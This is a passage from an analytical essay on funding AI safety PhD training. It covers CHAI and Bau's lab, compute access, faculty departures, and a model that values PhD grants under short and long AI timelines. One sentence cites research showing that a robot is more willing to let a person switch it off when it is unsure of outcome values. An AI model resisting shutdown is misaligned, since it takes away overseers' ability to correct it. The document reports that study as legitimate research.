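CHAI, which Stuart Russell founded in 2016, is more a network of labs than a single lab. CHAI's *Our People* page lists ten professors at four universities, seven research fellows (mostly postdocs) and 20 PhD students. Eleven of the students name Russell as an advisor, five of them jointly with another professor, and five of the postdocs work with him. That would give him 16 trainees, but the real number is probably a little lower because the page seems out of date. Two of the "current" students started in 2019, and one professor's entry still describes a July 2018 move as planned.

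Hadfield-Menell did his PhD at CHAI and now runs the Algorithmic Alignment Group. He says the group studies the internals of AI systems, learning from human feedback, and the social structures needed to oversee AI. He gets so many enquiries that he asks applicants to fill in a form instead of emailing him, and he typically can't meet them outside the admissions process. The group's home page doesn't list members, but the group has at least one postdoc, Trivedi, who works on cooperative AI.

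Bau's group studies interpretability, which means examining what happens inside an AI system to work out how it produces its answers. Bau became an assistant professor in 2022, and his CV lists 11 PhD students and seven postdocs. Three of the postdocs have left, and another is due to arrive in October 2026.

Krueger moved from Cambridge to Montreal, according to MATS's *David Krueger*. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. He is on leave from the university for 2026 and isn't taking new students. Mila, the Quebec AI institute he belongs to, still lists current students under his name, though.

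CHAI and Bau's group each have three or four PhD students per postdoc. That is close to the ratio in US biology and far below the 23 students per postdoc in computer science as a whole. Students in these two groups may therefore get help from postdocs that most machine learning students lack.

### Who leads the papers

Bau's CV lists 23 conference papers dated 2025 or 2026, including two accepted but not yet published. His PhD students were first authors on ten of them, and a postdoc was first author on two. Master's students or people from other groups led the rest. This supports the idea that students in machine learning lead projects that postdocs would lead in a biology lab. Eight of the 11 PhD students led at least one paper, so the output doesn't depend on just one or two students.

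The postdocs also seem to work with the students. One of them led the 2026 report *Agents of Chaos*, whose authors include five of Bau's PhD students. But co-authorship only hints that postdocs help students learn, because in the study that scored biology students' writing, having postdocs in the lab predicted skill growth only if they joined the lab's discussions.

It is harder to tell who chooses the projects. Students in Bau's group have studied the internals of language models, image generators and a system that predicts how proteins fold. One would expect this if the PI sets the general approach and students decide where to apply it, but Bau may have suggested the applications too.

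One CHAI student, Rohin Shah, clearly had a lot of freedom to change topics. He began his PhD in 2014 working on program synthesis (getting computers to write programs). According to CHAI, he joined the centre in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that building safe AI was important, and he now works on safety at Google DeepMind. A PI paying him to deliver results on program synthesis would have had good reason to object to the switch.

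### Where CHAI's students go

CHAI's page lists later jobs for 15 former PhD students. Three are professors (at Stanford, MIT and Princeton), seven work at companies and five at nonprofits. At least eight work directly on AI safety.

Most of the 12 people outside universities would count as dropouts in the study of group size, but at least seven of them work in AI safety. Five of the 12 work at Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Meta, and the Future of Life Institute would count their work there as a loss.

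Some of the later research (*L*) comes from people the graduates train. Dorsa Sadigh, a former CHAI student who is now at Stanford, supervised Erdem Biyik's PhD. Biyik then did a postdoc at CHAI and became a professor at the University of Southern California. Similarly, one of CHAI's current students did his master's under Hadfield-Menell.

These careers don't show how much CHAI taught anyone, because Berkeley can choose from very strong applicants. At least three of the current PhD students had been CHAI interns, so the centre had seen them work before they enrolled. The internships may also help train PhD students, because some interns work with a PhD student instead of a professor, which gives that student practice in supervising.

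The alumni list can't be used to calculate a completion rate. Two of the 15 entries describe people who had moved to other organisations but were still pursuing the PhD when someone wrote the entry. A student who quit in the second year to do something unrelated might not be listed.

### Several safe papers or one hard problem

Machine learning conferences have fixed deadlines, and employers can easily count the papers a student publishes there. Suppose a student has four years left and wants a job that requires at least three papers to get an interview. A safe project takes eight months and has an 80% chance of producing a paper. A hard problem takes two years and has a 40% chance of producing one paper worth ten ordinary ones.

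| | Six safe projects | The hard problem and three safe projects |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, in ordinary papers | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Chance of at least three papers | 98% | 67% |

The hard problem is better for science but worse for the student. Even if employers counted a solution as three papers, her chance of an interview would rise only to 71%, because she will probably fail to solve the problem. Employers would have to give her credit for a good attempt that failed, which is difficult to judge from a CV.

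Conference papers can still add up to work on a larger question. Rohit Gandikota, one of Bau's students, led six papers between 2023 and 2026 on related ways to erase or control what an AI model has learned. Eric Todd, another student, led a 2024 paper on how language models represent tasks and a 2026 paper that extended it. The pressure to publish is a greater obstacle to work on problems that can't be split into publishable steps, and a CV that lists only papers can't show how many such problems a group has avoided.

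Conference review doesn't necessarily delay access to the research. Bau's CV lists four manuscripts under review for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, in 2026. Three of them were already public by March, so other researchers could use the results while the students waited for credit for a conference publication.

### Compute and access to models

Togelius and Yannakakis (2023) describe a typical academic AI lab as having a few PhD students and perhaps a few dozen graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train AI models. They say that training the kind of gigantic model that companies build is "simply not possible" there. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) puts companies' computing power at more than 1,000 times that of universities. TheWrap's *Universities Are Woefully Under-Resourced For AI Research. They're Fighting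 To Change That* compares Stanford's 300 GPUs with the 1.8 million that Microsoft was expected to have, which is 6,000 times as many, but Microsoft presumably uses many of its chips to serve customers rather than for research.

Many safety questions don't require training a huge model, but they do require different kinds of access to one. Suppose a student wants to know why language models give false answers:

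| What she can use | What she can study |
|---|---|
| Only a model's replies | How often it gives false answers, and to which questions |
| The internals of a finished model | Whether a deliberate falsehood looks different inside the model from an honest mistake |
| A company's training process | Whether a change in training prevents false answers in the company's strongest model |

Bau has tried to make the second kind of access cheaper. He directs the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project with $9 million in funding from the National Science Foundation that lets researchers inspect and alter large models remotely. Bau says using it is like having a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) on one's own laptop.

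The service works only for open models, whose developers have released those numbers, so students can't use it to look inside closed ones. What they learn from open models may not hold for stronger models. *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, which Bau, Hadfield-Menell and Krueger wrote with others in 2024, argues that seeing only a model's replies is not enough to audit it rigorously.

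Limited access may also push groups towards questions that need little computing. The Algorithmic Alignment Group's *Research* lists 2025 papers on how companies' choices influence the misuse of video deepfakes and on managing the risks of open models. But these questions are important, and a group with plenty of computing power might have chosen them too.

### When companies hire the teachers

Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied what happens to students when AI professors leave. They identified 221 professors at North American universities who moved to industry between 2004 and 2018, some of whom kept a part-time university post. They compared AI start-ups founded by graduates of universities that had lost more professors with those founded by graduates of universities that had lost fewer.

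After professors left, students from the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant when the departing professors were tenured, worked at top universities or specialized in deep learning. Gofman and Jin think this most likely happened because the students learned less about AI, and they argue that shocks to a whole city or university are unlikely to explain the results.

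Their study measures entrepreneurship, not research skill. If a professor joins a company and hires her two best students, the university will produce fewer founders even if those students are excellent researchers. A student could also learn enough to start a company but never learn to design a convincing experiment. The results are still a warning, because both research and AI start-ups depend on technical knowledge that students get partly from professors.

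Alignment groups have lost teachers as well. Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's ten professors, went to Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead its safety and alignment work. Of the three postdocs who have left Bau's group, one became a professor at Boston University and the other two joined Anthropic and World Labs. Advocacy can also draw professors away, as Krueger's leave shows. Some professors return, as Pieter Abbeel, also of CHAI, did after working at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017.

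Losing senior students can do as much harm as losing a professor. Suppose a professor spends six hours a week teaching six junior students, and each of two senior students spends three. Each junior then gets two hours a week. If a company hires both senior students a year before they would have finished, that falls to one hour, the same as if the professor had left. Nobody compensates the juniors for the lost teaching, although the company pays the senior students well.

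These moves also change what universities contribute to safety research, but the universities' share of AI safety papers depends on whether joint papers with companies count. Suppose that out of 100 papers, universities write 45 alone, companies write 20 alone and they write 35 together. The universities' share is 80% if joint papers count and 45% if they don't. Either figure could exaggerate their share of the research, because companies publish some work as blog posts and keep some private.

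### The disagreement over academic groups

Klyman and colleagues argue that universities should lead in training the next generation and doing research in the public interest. In AI safety, the public needs some experts who can criticise AI companies without risking their jobs. University researchers are freer to do this, but not completely free, because many students later work for companies, as nearly half of the former CHAI students on the list did.

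Academic groups can also work on a problem for a long time. In 2016 Hadfield-Menell and his advisors at CHAI described a type of problem known as an assistance game, in which a robot has to help a person without knowing exactly what the person wants. A year later they showed that a robot is more likely to let a person switch it off if it is unsure how valuable different outcomes are. Hadfield-Menell's own group was still publishing on assistance games in 2025, and students at CHAI work on them too. This persistence could also be a weakness if students choose the topic mainly because their supervisors know it well.

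Critics say academic groups are slow and far from the strongest models, and there is also disagreement about which problems are worth studying. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the company's interpretability team says it has given up trying to fully reverse-engineer AI models. It now picks problems it considers critical to advanced AI going well, and measures progress on tasks that stand in for those problems. The team thinks more researchers should do the same, in universities as well as companies.

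Neel Nanda, who leads the team, argues in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that researchers can very easily fool themselves without an objective task to test their ideas on, and that an insight can be true without being useful. He doesn't think all research has to be applied, and he leaves some room for research driven by curiosity.

Bau was asked to give a response at a workshop in December 2025. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) compares interpretability to Venetian glassmaking during its 17th-century upheaval. Students in his group have spent years on questions such as how a language model picks the fruit out of a list. These questions may be useful for safety one day, but they were not chosen for an immediate use.

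Nanda's first point is a good one for training, because a beginner needs to find out when she is wrong. But an objective score doesn't guarantee that she will, as the student with the leaked test questions found. AI agents also work best when they can score their own attempts. If academic groups worked only on problems with a clear score, they would compete with agents, and their students would get less practice in judging whether a score means anything.

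Another argument for academic groups is that one senior researcher can train many students. Russell's 16 trainees are far more than a company would usually ask one scientist to teach. This is an advantage only if somebody has time for each trainee, which is why the postdocs matter.

### What a funder can check

A funder can learn a good deal about a group from a few questions, and should put some of them to students without the PI present:

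- **Who helped with your last experiment?** A group may have several postdocs who rarely talk to students. A useful answer names someone who argued about the design or found a mistake.
- **Who proposed your last two projects, and what did you change?** An assigned project is fine in the first year. If a fourth-year student has never chosen a question, she is probably getting little practice at it.
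- **Who would supervise you if your PI left?** Another professor should know the work well enough to take over. CHAI's joint supervision helps with this, while a student in a small group may have nobody.
- **Which models can you use, and how?** The answer should match the research plan. A student who proposes to study the internals of a closed model needs an agreement with the company that owns it.

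The PI should also provide a list of everyone who started in the group in a given period, including those who left without a degree. Suppose group A's website lists ten former students, eight of whom do safety research, and group B's lists ten, six of whom do. If A took in 20 students over those years and B took in ten, then only 40% of A's entrants went on to do safety research, compared with 60% of B's, even though A looks better on the websites. The funder should ask why people left, since some may have found that research didn't suit them and been right to stop early.

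Even a complete list of a group's former students doesn't show how much of their success came from training and how much from selection. Comparing them with applicants who turned down an offer from the group partly addresses this. Those applicants impressed the same professor, so they are a fairer comparison than the average PhD student, although they may have declined because they had a better offer.

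Any single group will have few students. If two groups each took in 15 students and their success rates were 60% and 40%, the difference would be three people, which could easily be luck. A funder could pool the records of several groups to learn what tends to work, but it shouldn't rank individual groups on a gap that small.

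## What a doctoral grant is worth under short and long timelines

Even in a good group, a student who starts a PhD now will do most of her research after she graduates, and that later work will help only if human research still matters by then. The funder in the first section accounted for this doubt by counting later research at a quarter of its full value. A more careful funder would weight each year's research separately, based on its timelines, meaning its estimates of when AI systems will be able to do most research work.

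### Weighting each year

Suppose there is a fixed chance each year, *λ*, that further human research of this kind stops mattering, perhaps because AI systems do it better. Research done in year *t* then counts at (1 − *λ*)^*t* of its full value. If *λ* is 30%, the first year's research counts at 0.70, the second year's at 0.49 and the fifth year's at 0.17. Before costs, a grant is worth

value = Σ (1 − *λ*)^*t* × *y*(*t*) over the PhD years + *c* × Σ (1 − *λ*)^*t* × *y*(*t*) over later years

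where *y*(*t*) is the student's output in year *t*. The PhD years make up *N* and the later years make up *L*. The share of her later research that the grant caused is *c*. If she would have produced 1.2 units a year without the grant and produces 1.5 with it, *c* is 0.3/1.5, or 0.2. The formula counts the PhD years in full, which assumes that nobody would have done that research otherwise.

An invented student produces 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 units of research in the five years of her PhD, then 1.5 units a year for ten years. The first calculation assumes that the grant caused all of her later research, so *c* is 1. If *λ* is 5%, the PhD years are worth 2.49 and the later years 8.85, for a total of 11.34, of which 78% comes after graduation. If *λ* is 30%, the PhD years are worth 0.90 and the later years 0.57, for a total of 1.47, of which 39% comes after graduation.

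Few grants cause all of someone's later research. If *c* is 0.2, the totals fall to 4.26 and 1.02. Even 0.2 may be too high for a strong applicant, since most runners-up for the NSF fellowship finished a PhD anyway.

The funder could instead pay a postdoc who already produces 1.5 units a year. If the post lasts two years and teaches the postdoc nothing, it is worth 2.78 units when *λ* is 5% and 1.79 when *λ* is 30%.

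| *λ* | Chance that the research still matters after five years | PhD, *c* = 1 | PhD, *c* = 0.2 | Two-year postdoc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 14.94 | 5.22 | 2.91 |
| 5% | 77% | 11.34 | 4.26 | 2.78 |
| 20% | 33% | 3.13 | 1.73 | 2.16 |
| 30% | 17% | 1.47 | 1.02 | 1.79 |
| 60% | 1% | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.84 |

The postdoc overtakes the PhD at a *λ* of about 26% if *c* is 1, but at only about 14% if *c* is 0.2. Two funders with the same timelines can therefore disagree about PhDs because they have different views of how much the training changes.

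### Dividing by cost

A PhD also costs more than a two-year postdoc. Suppose a PhD student costs $72,000 a year, with $40,000 for the stipend, $30,000 for tuition and $2,000 for research expenses. Five years then cost $360,000, or $210,000 if the university waives tuition. If a postdoc costs $100,000 a year, with $80,000 for salary and $20,000 for benefits and expenses, two years cost $200,000. The stipend and salary match what the Future of Life Institute pays, and the other costs are assumptions.

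| Value per $100,000 | *λ* = 5% | *λ* = 30% |
|---|---|---|
| PhD with tuition, *c* = 1 | 3.15 | 0.41 |
| PhD with tuition, *c* = 0.2 | 1.18 | 0.28 |
| PhD without tuition, *c* = 1 | 5.40 | 0.70 |
| PhD without tuition, *c* = 0.2 | 2.03 | 0.48 |
| Postdoc | 1.39 | 0.89 |

With long timelines and a *c* of 0.2, the PhD is a better buy than the postdoc if the university waives tuition, and a worse one if the funder pays it. With short timelines, the postdoc is the better buy in every row.

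These figures apply if the funder commits to paying for all five years. If it renewed the grant each year and stopped once the research no longer mattered, it would pay for an average of 1 + 0.7 + 0.49 + 0.34 + 0.24 = 2.77 years when *λ* is 30%. The expected cost of the PhD with tuition would fall to about $200,000, and its value per $100,000 would rise from 0.28 to 0.51 if *c* is 0.2. A postdoc on the same terms would yield 1.05, so the ranking would stay the same. Yearly renewal would make the student's position less secure, which may put off good applicants.

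### The fast view

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published one of the shortest AI timelines. Its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on automated AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. The update also gives a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028. These forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows AI development on purpose.

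The end of 2027 was about 13 and a half months away when they published. A 35% chance over that period is about 32% a year, and a 65% chance is about 60% a year. A *λ* of 30% is slightly below even the low end of this forecast. If *λ* is 60%, about 95% of the PhD's value comes before graduation, even when *c* is 1.

Human research might still matter after either milestone. Automated researchers might outperform people who have no AI, while people who direct AI systems still add something. A deliberate slowdown, which Lifland and his colleagues are calling for, would also lower *λ*. Suppose full white-collar automation has a 50% chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody slows down, and there is a 40% chance of a slowdown that rules it out. The overall chance is then 30%, or about 27% a year.

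The group's main new evidence is a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Outsiders therefore can't check the figure the forecast relies on most. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt any would undermine the main conclusions.

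### The slow view

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave a median of 2047.

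Multiplying these medians gives rough estimates of a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050, which is about 2% a year in both cases. The institute's definition of AGI requires a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

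AI systems could take over research on AI well before they meet that definition, because the research does not require them to be good at law or accounting. A *λ* of 2% is therefore probably too low for valuing a PhD, even if the experts are right about AGI.

The definition of full automation can greatly change the estimate of *λ*, even when the same people answer. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that a late-2024 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2042 for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation. These dates imply values of *λ* of about 4% and 1% a year.

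### Choosing between the forecasts

Recent forecasting records are evidence against the view that AI will progress slowly. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated the last 18 months of AI progress the most, and that AI experts underestimated it too. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, for example, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. METR had already measured a model at 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

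There is also evidence against the fast view. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that AI systems handle much shorter tasks in real work at OpenAI and Google than the benchmarks suggest, and that the gap is growing. But he uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it hasn't released figures of the same quality. METR's report is about Anthropic, so the two sides are partly describing different companies.

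Several forecasts fall in between. The philosopher Toby Ord thinks transformative AI, which would change the world on a very large scale, is probably a decade away, according to *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). If that means an even chance within ten years, *λ* is about 7%. In August, Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave a 60% chance that AI would fully automate coding at a leading company by January 2030, and 80% by January 2035. That is about 24% a year until 2030 and 13% a year over the following five years. A constant *λ* can't represent that fall, and people would still have research to do after coding was automated.

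Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks plans that need more time than that are bad, and so are plans with no fallback if 2027 passes without such a researcher.

Forecasts can also change several times during one PhD. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April two of the group's forecasters had moved their median dates about a year and a half earlier. A student who started in autumn 2025 has seen both revisions as well as November's, and probably has about four years left.

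A range of 5% to 30% seems reasonable for a funder that does not fully trust either view. The funder should average each grant's value across those rates rather than use the middle rate. Suppose it thinks 5% and 30% are equally likely, and *c* is 0.2. The PhD is then worth an average of 2.64 before costs, and the postdoc 2.28. If the funder averaged the rates first and used 17.5%, the PhD would be worth 1.99 and the postdoc 2.26, so it would choose the postdoc. Averaging the rates gives too little weight to the PhD's high value if timelines turn out to be long.

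Ord (2026) similarly argues in *Broad Timelines* for planning across the whole range of possible dates for AI's arrival. For example, building up a research field keeps much of its value because it can do more good if AI arrives late. A funder can support both PhDs and work that produces results sooner, but a prospective student usually has to choose one.

### Whether to start a PhD now

The case for a PhD rests mainly on *c*. Gleave, Ortega and McGowan, in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, argue that it is usually the best way to become a research lead, someone who comes up with research ideas, picks the good ones and decides how to respond to results. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, by someone who left a German PhD in AI safety, makes the case against, while acknowledging some good reasons to do one. Their arguments dispute different parts of the calculation:

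| Argument | Input it disputes |
|---|---|
| A good mentor teaches a student to judge research ideas | Raises *c* |
| Someone who can't get a safety job has few other ways to learn | Raises *c* |
| A safety student may take a place from someone who would have worked on something else | Raises the share of PhD output that would not have happened anyway |
| Most academic papers never influence a company or a government | Lowers output during the PhD |
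| Universities lack computing power and access to the strongest models | Lowers output during the PhD |
| Long projects and rare meetings make for slow feedback | Lowers *c* |
| A PhD takes three to seven years | Delays the most productive years, which costs more when *λ* is high |

The two essays disagree most directly about feedback. Gleave and his co-authors point out that testing an idea can take six months, while an experienced mentor may see at once whether it is promising. A student who proposes an idea every week can therefore learn much faster than someone working alone. The former student replies that supervisors may offer only one meeting a week and may not know the topic well. Both essays agree that the mentor matters greatly, so *c* depends more on the supervisor than on the degree.

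Gleave and colleagues estimate that becoming a research lead takes about five years. They find the PhD unattractive if transformative AI is likely within five years, but much better if it is ten years away, because that leaves five years to contribute. This comparison assumes the student knows the date. If AI has a 50% chance of making her research irrelevant within ten years, and the hazard rate *λ* is constant, it has a 29% chance of doing so before she finishes a five-year PhD, and there is a 35% chance that her research still matters after 15 years. In the comments on *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, one reader objected that nobody should wait five years to start research when AI could arrive in one. Another replied that research doesn't have to be useful in every possible world.

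The objection is also too strong because students do research while they train. In the example, 61% of the PhD's value comes before graduation when *λ* is 30% and *c* is 1. A programme that starts with two years of classes, or a PhD on a topic unrelated to safety, is better described as waiting.

### Leaving early

A student can also leave if timelines shorten. One former student planned, before starting the PhD, to reassess it later. When the time came, the student was unhappy and unproductive, no longer believed in the work's impact, and left. Starting a five-year PhD therefore does not necessarily commit someone to all five years.

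Suppose the student in the example can leave after two years for a job in which she would produce 1.0 unit a year for three years and 1.2 a year for the next ten. If *λ* is 30%, all her output from the day she decides is worth 2.47 if she leaves and 2.32 if she stays. If *λ* is 5%, it is worth 10.55 if she leaves and 11.95 if she stays.

She gains little by leaving because she has already got through the least productive years. She would gain more if the job gave her computing power and models that she could not use at a university. Her funder may gain more than she does, because her departure frees three years of funding for someone else.

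### Urgent problems during the PhD

She could also stay and do more useful work sooner. Gleave and colleagues say that beginners can start with other people's ideas and with projects outside safety, because they first need to learn how to do research. When timelines are short, following that advice uses up much of the time she has for useful work. Suppose she instead spends her first two years on urgent safety problems set by a senior researcher, and produces 0.6 units a year. She gets less practice at choosing questions, so she later produces 1.35 units a year instead of 1.5.

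If *λ* is 30%, she gains 0.38 units from the earlier work and loses 0.06 later. If *λ* is 5%, she gains 0.56 and loses 0.88. A PI faces a similar choice between safe and exploratory projects, but here a funder who valued both outputs fully could still prefer the assigned work.

### Expertise for policy

A PhD may also help someone who wants to work on policy. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* argues that government agencies tend to care more about credentials than small start-ups do, and that larger organisations often rely on a PhD because they can't judge technical ability themselves. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* accepts that the degree can add credibility in AI governance, although machine learning employers care little about it.

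This argument contradicts the assumption that only later research counts towards *L*. It may also justify a lower *λ*, since governments could need people who can check AI companies' claims even after AI does most of the research. If *λ* is 15% for policy advice and 30% for research, there is a 44% chance that her advice will still matter when she graduates, compared with 17% for her research.

Students receive the credential only at the end, however, so a student who leaves after two years doesn't get its full value. She might know enough by then to explain to a legislative committee why a company's safety test is weak, but without the degree she would have to persuade the committee to listen to her.
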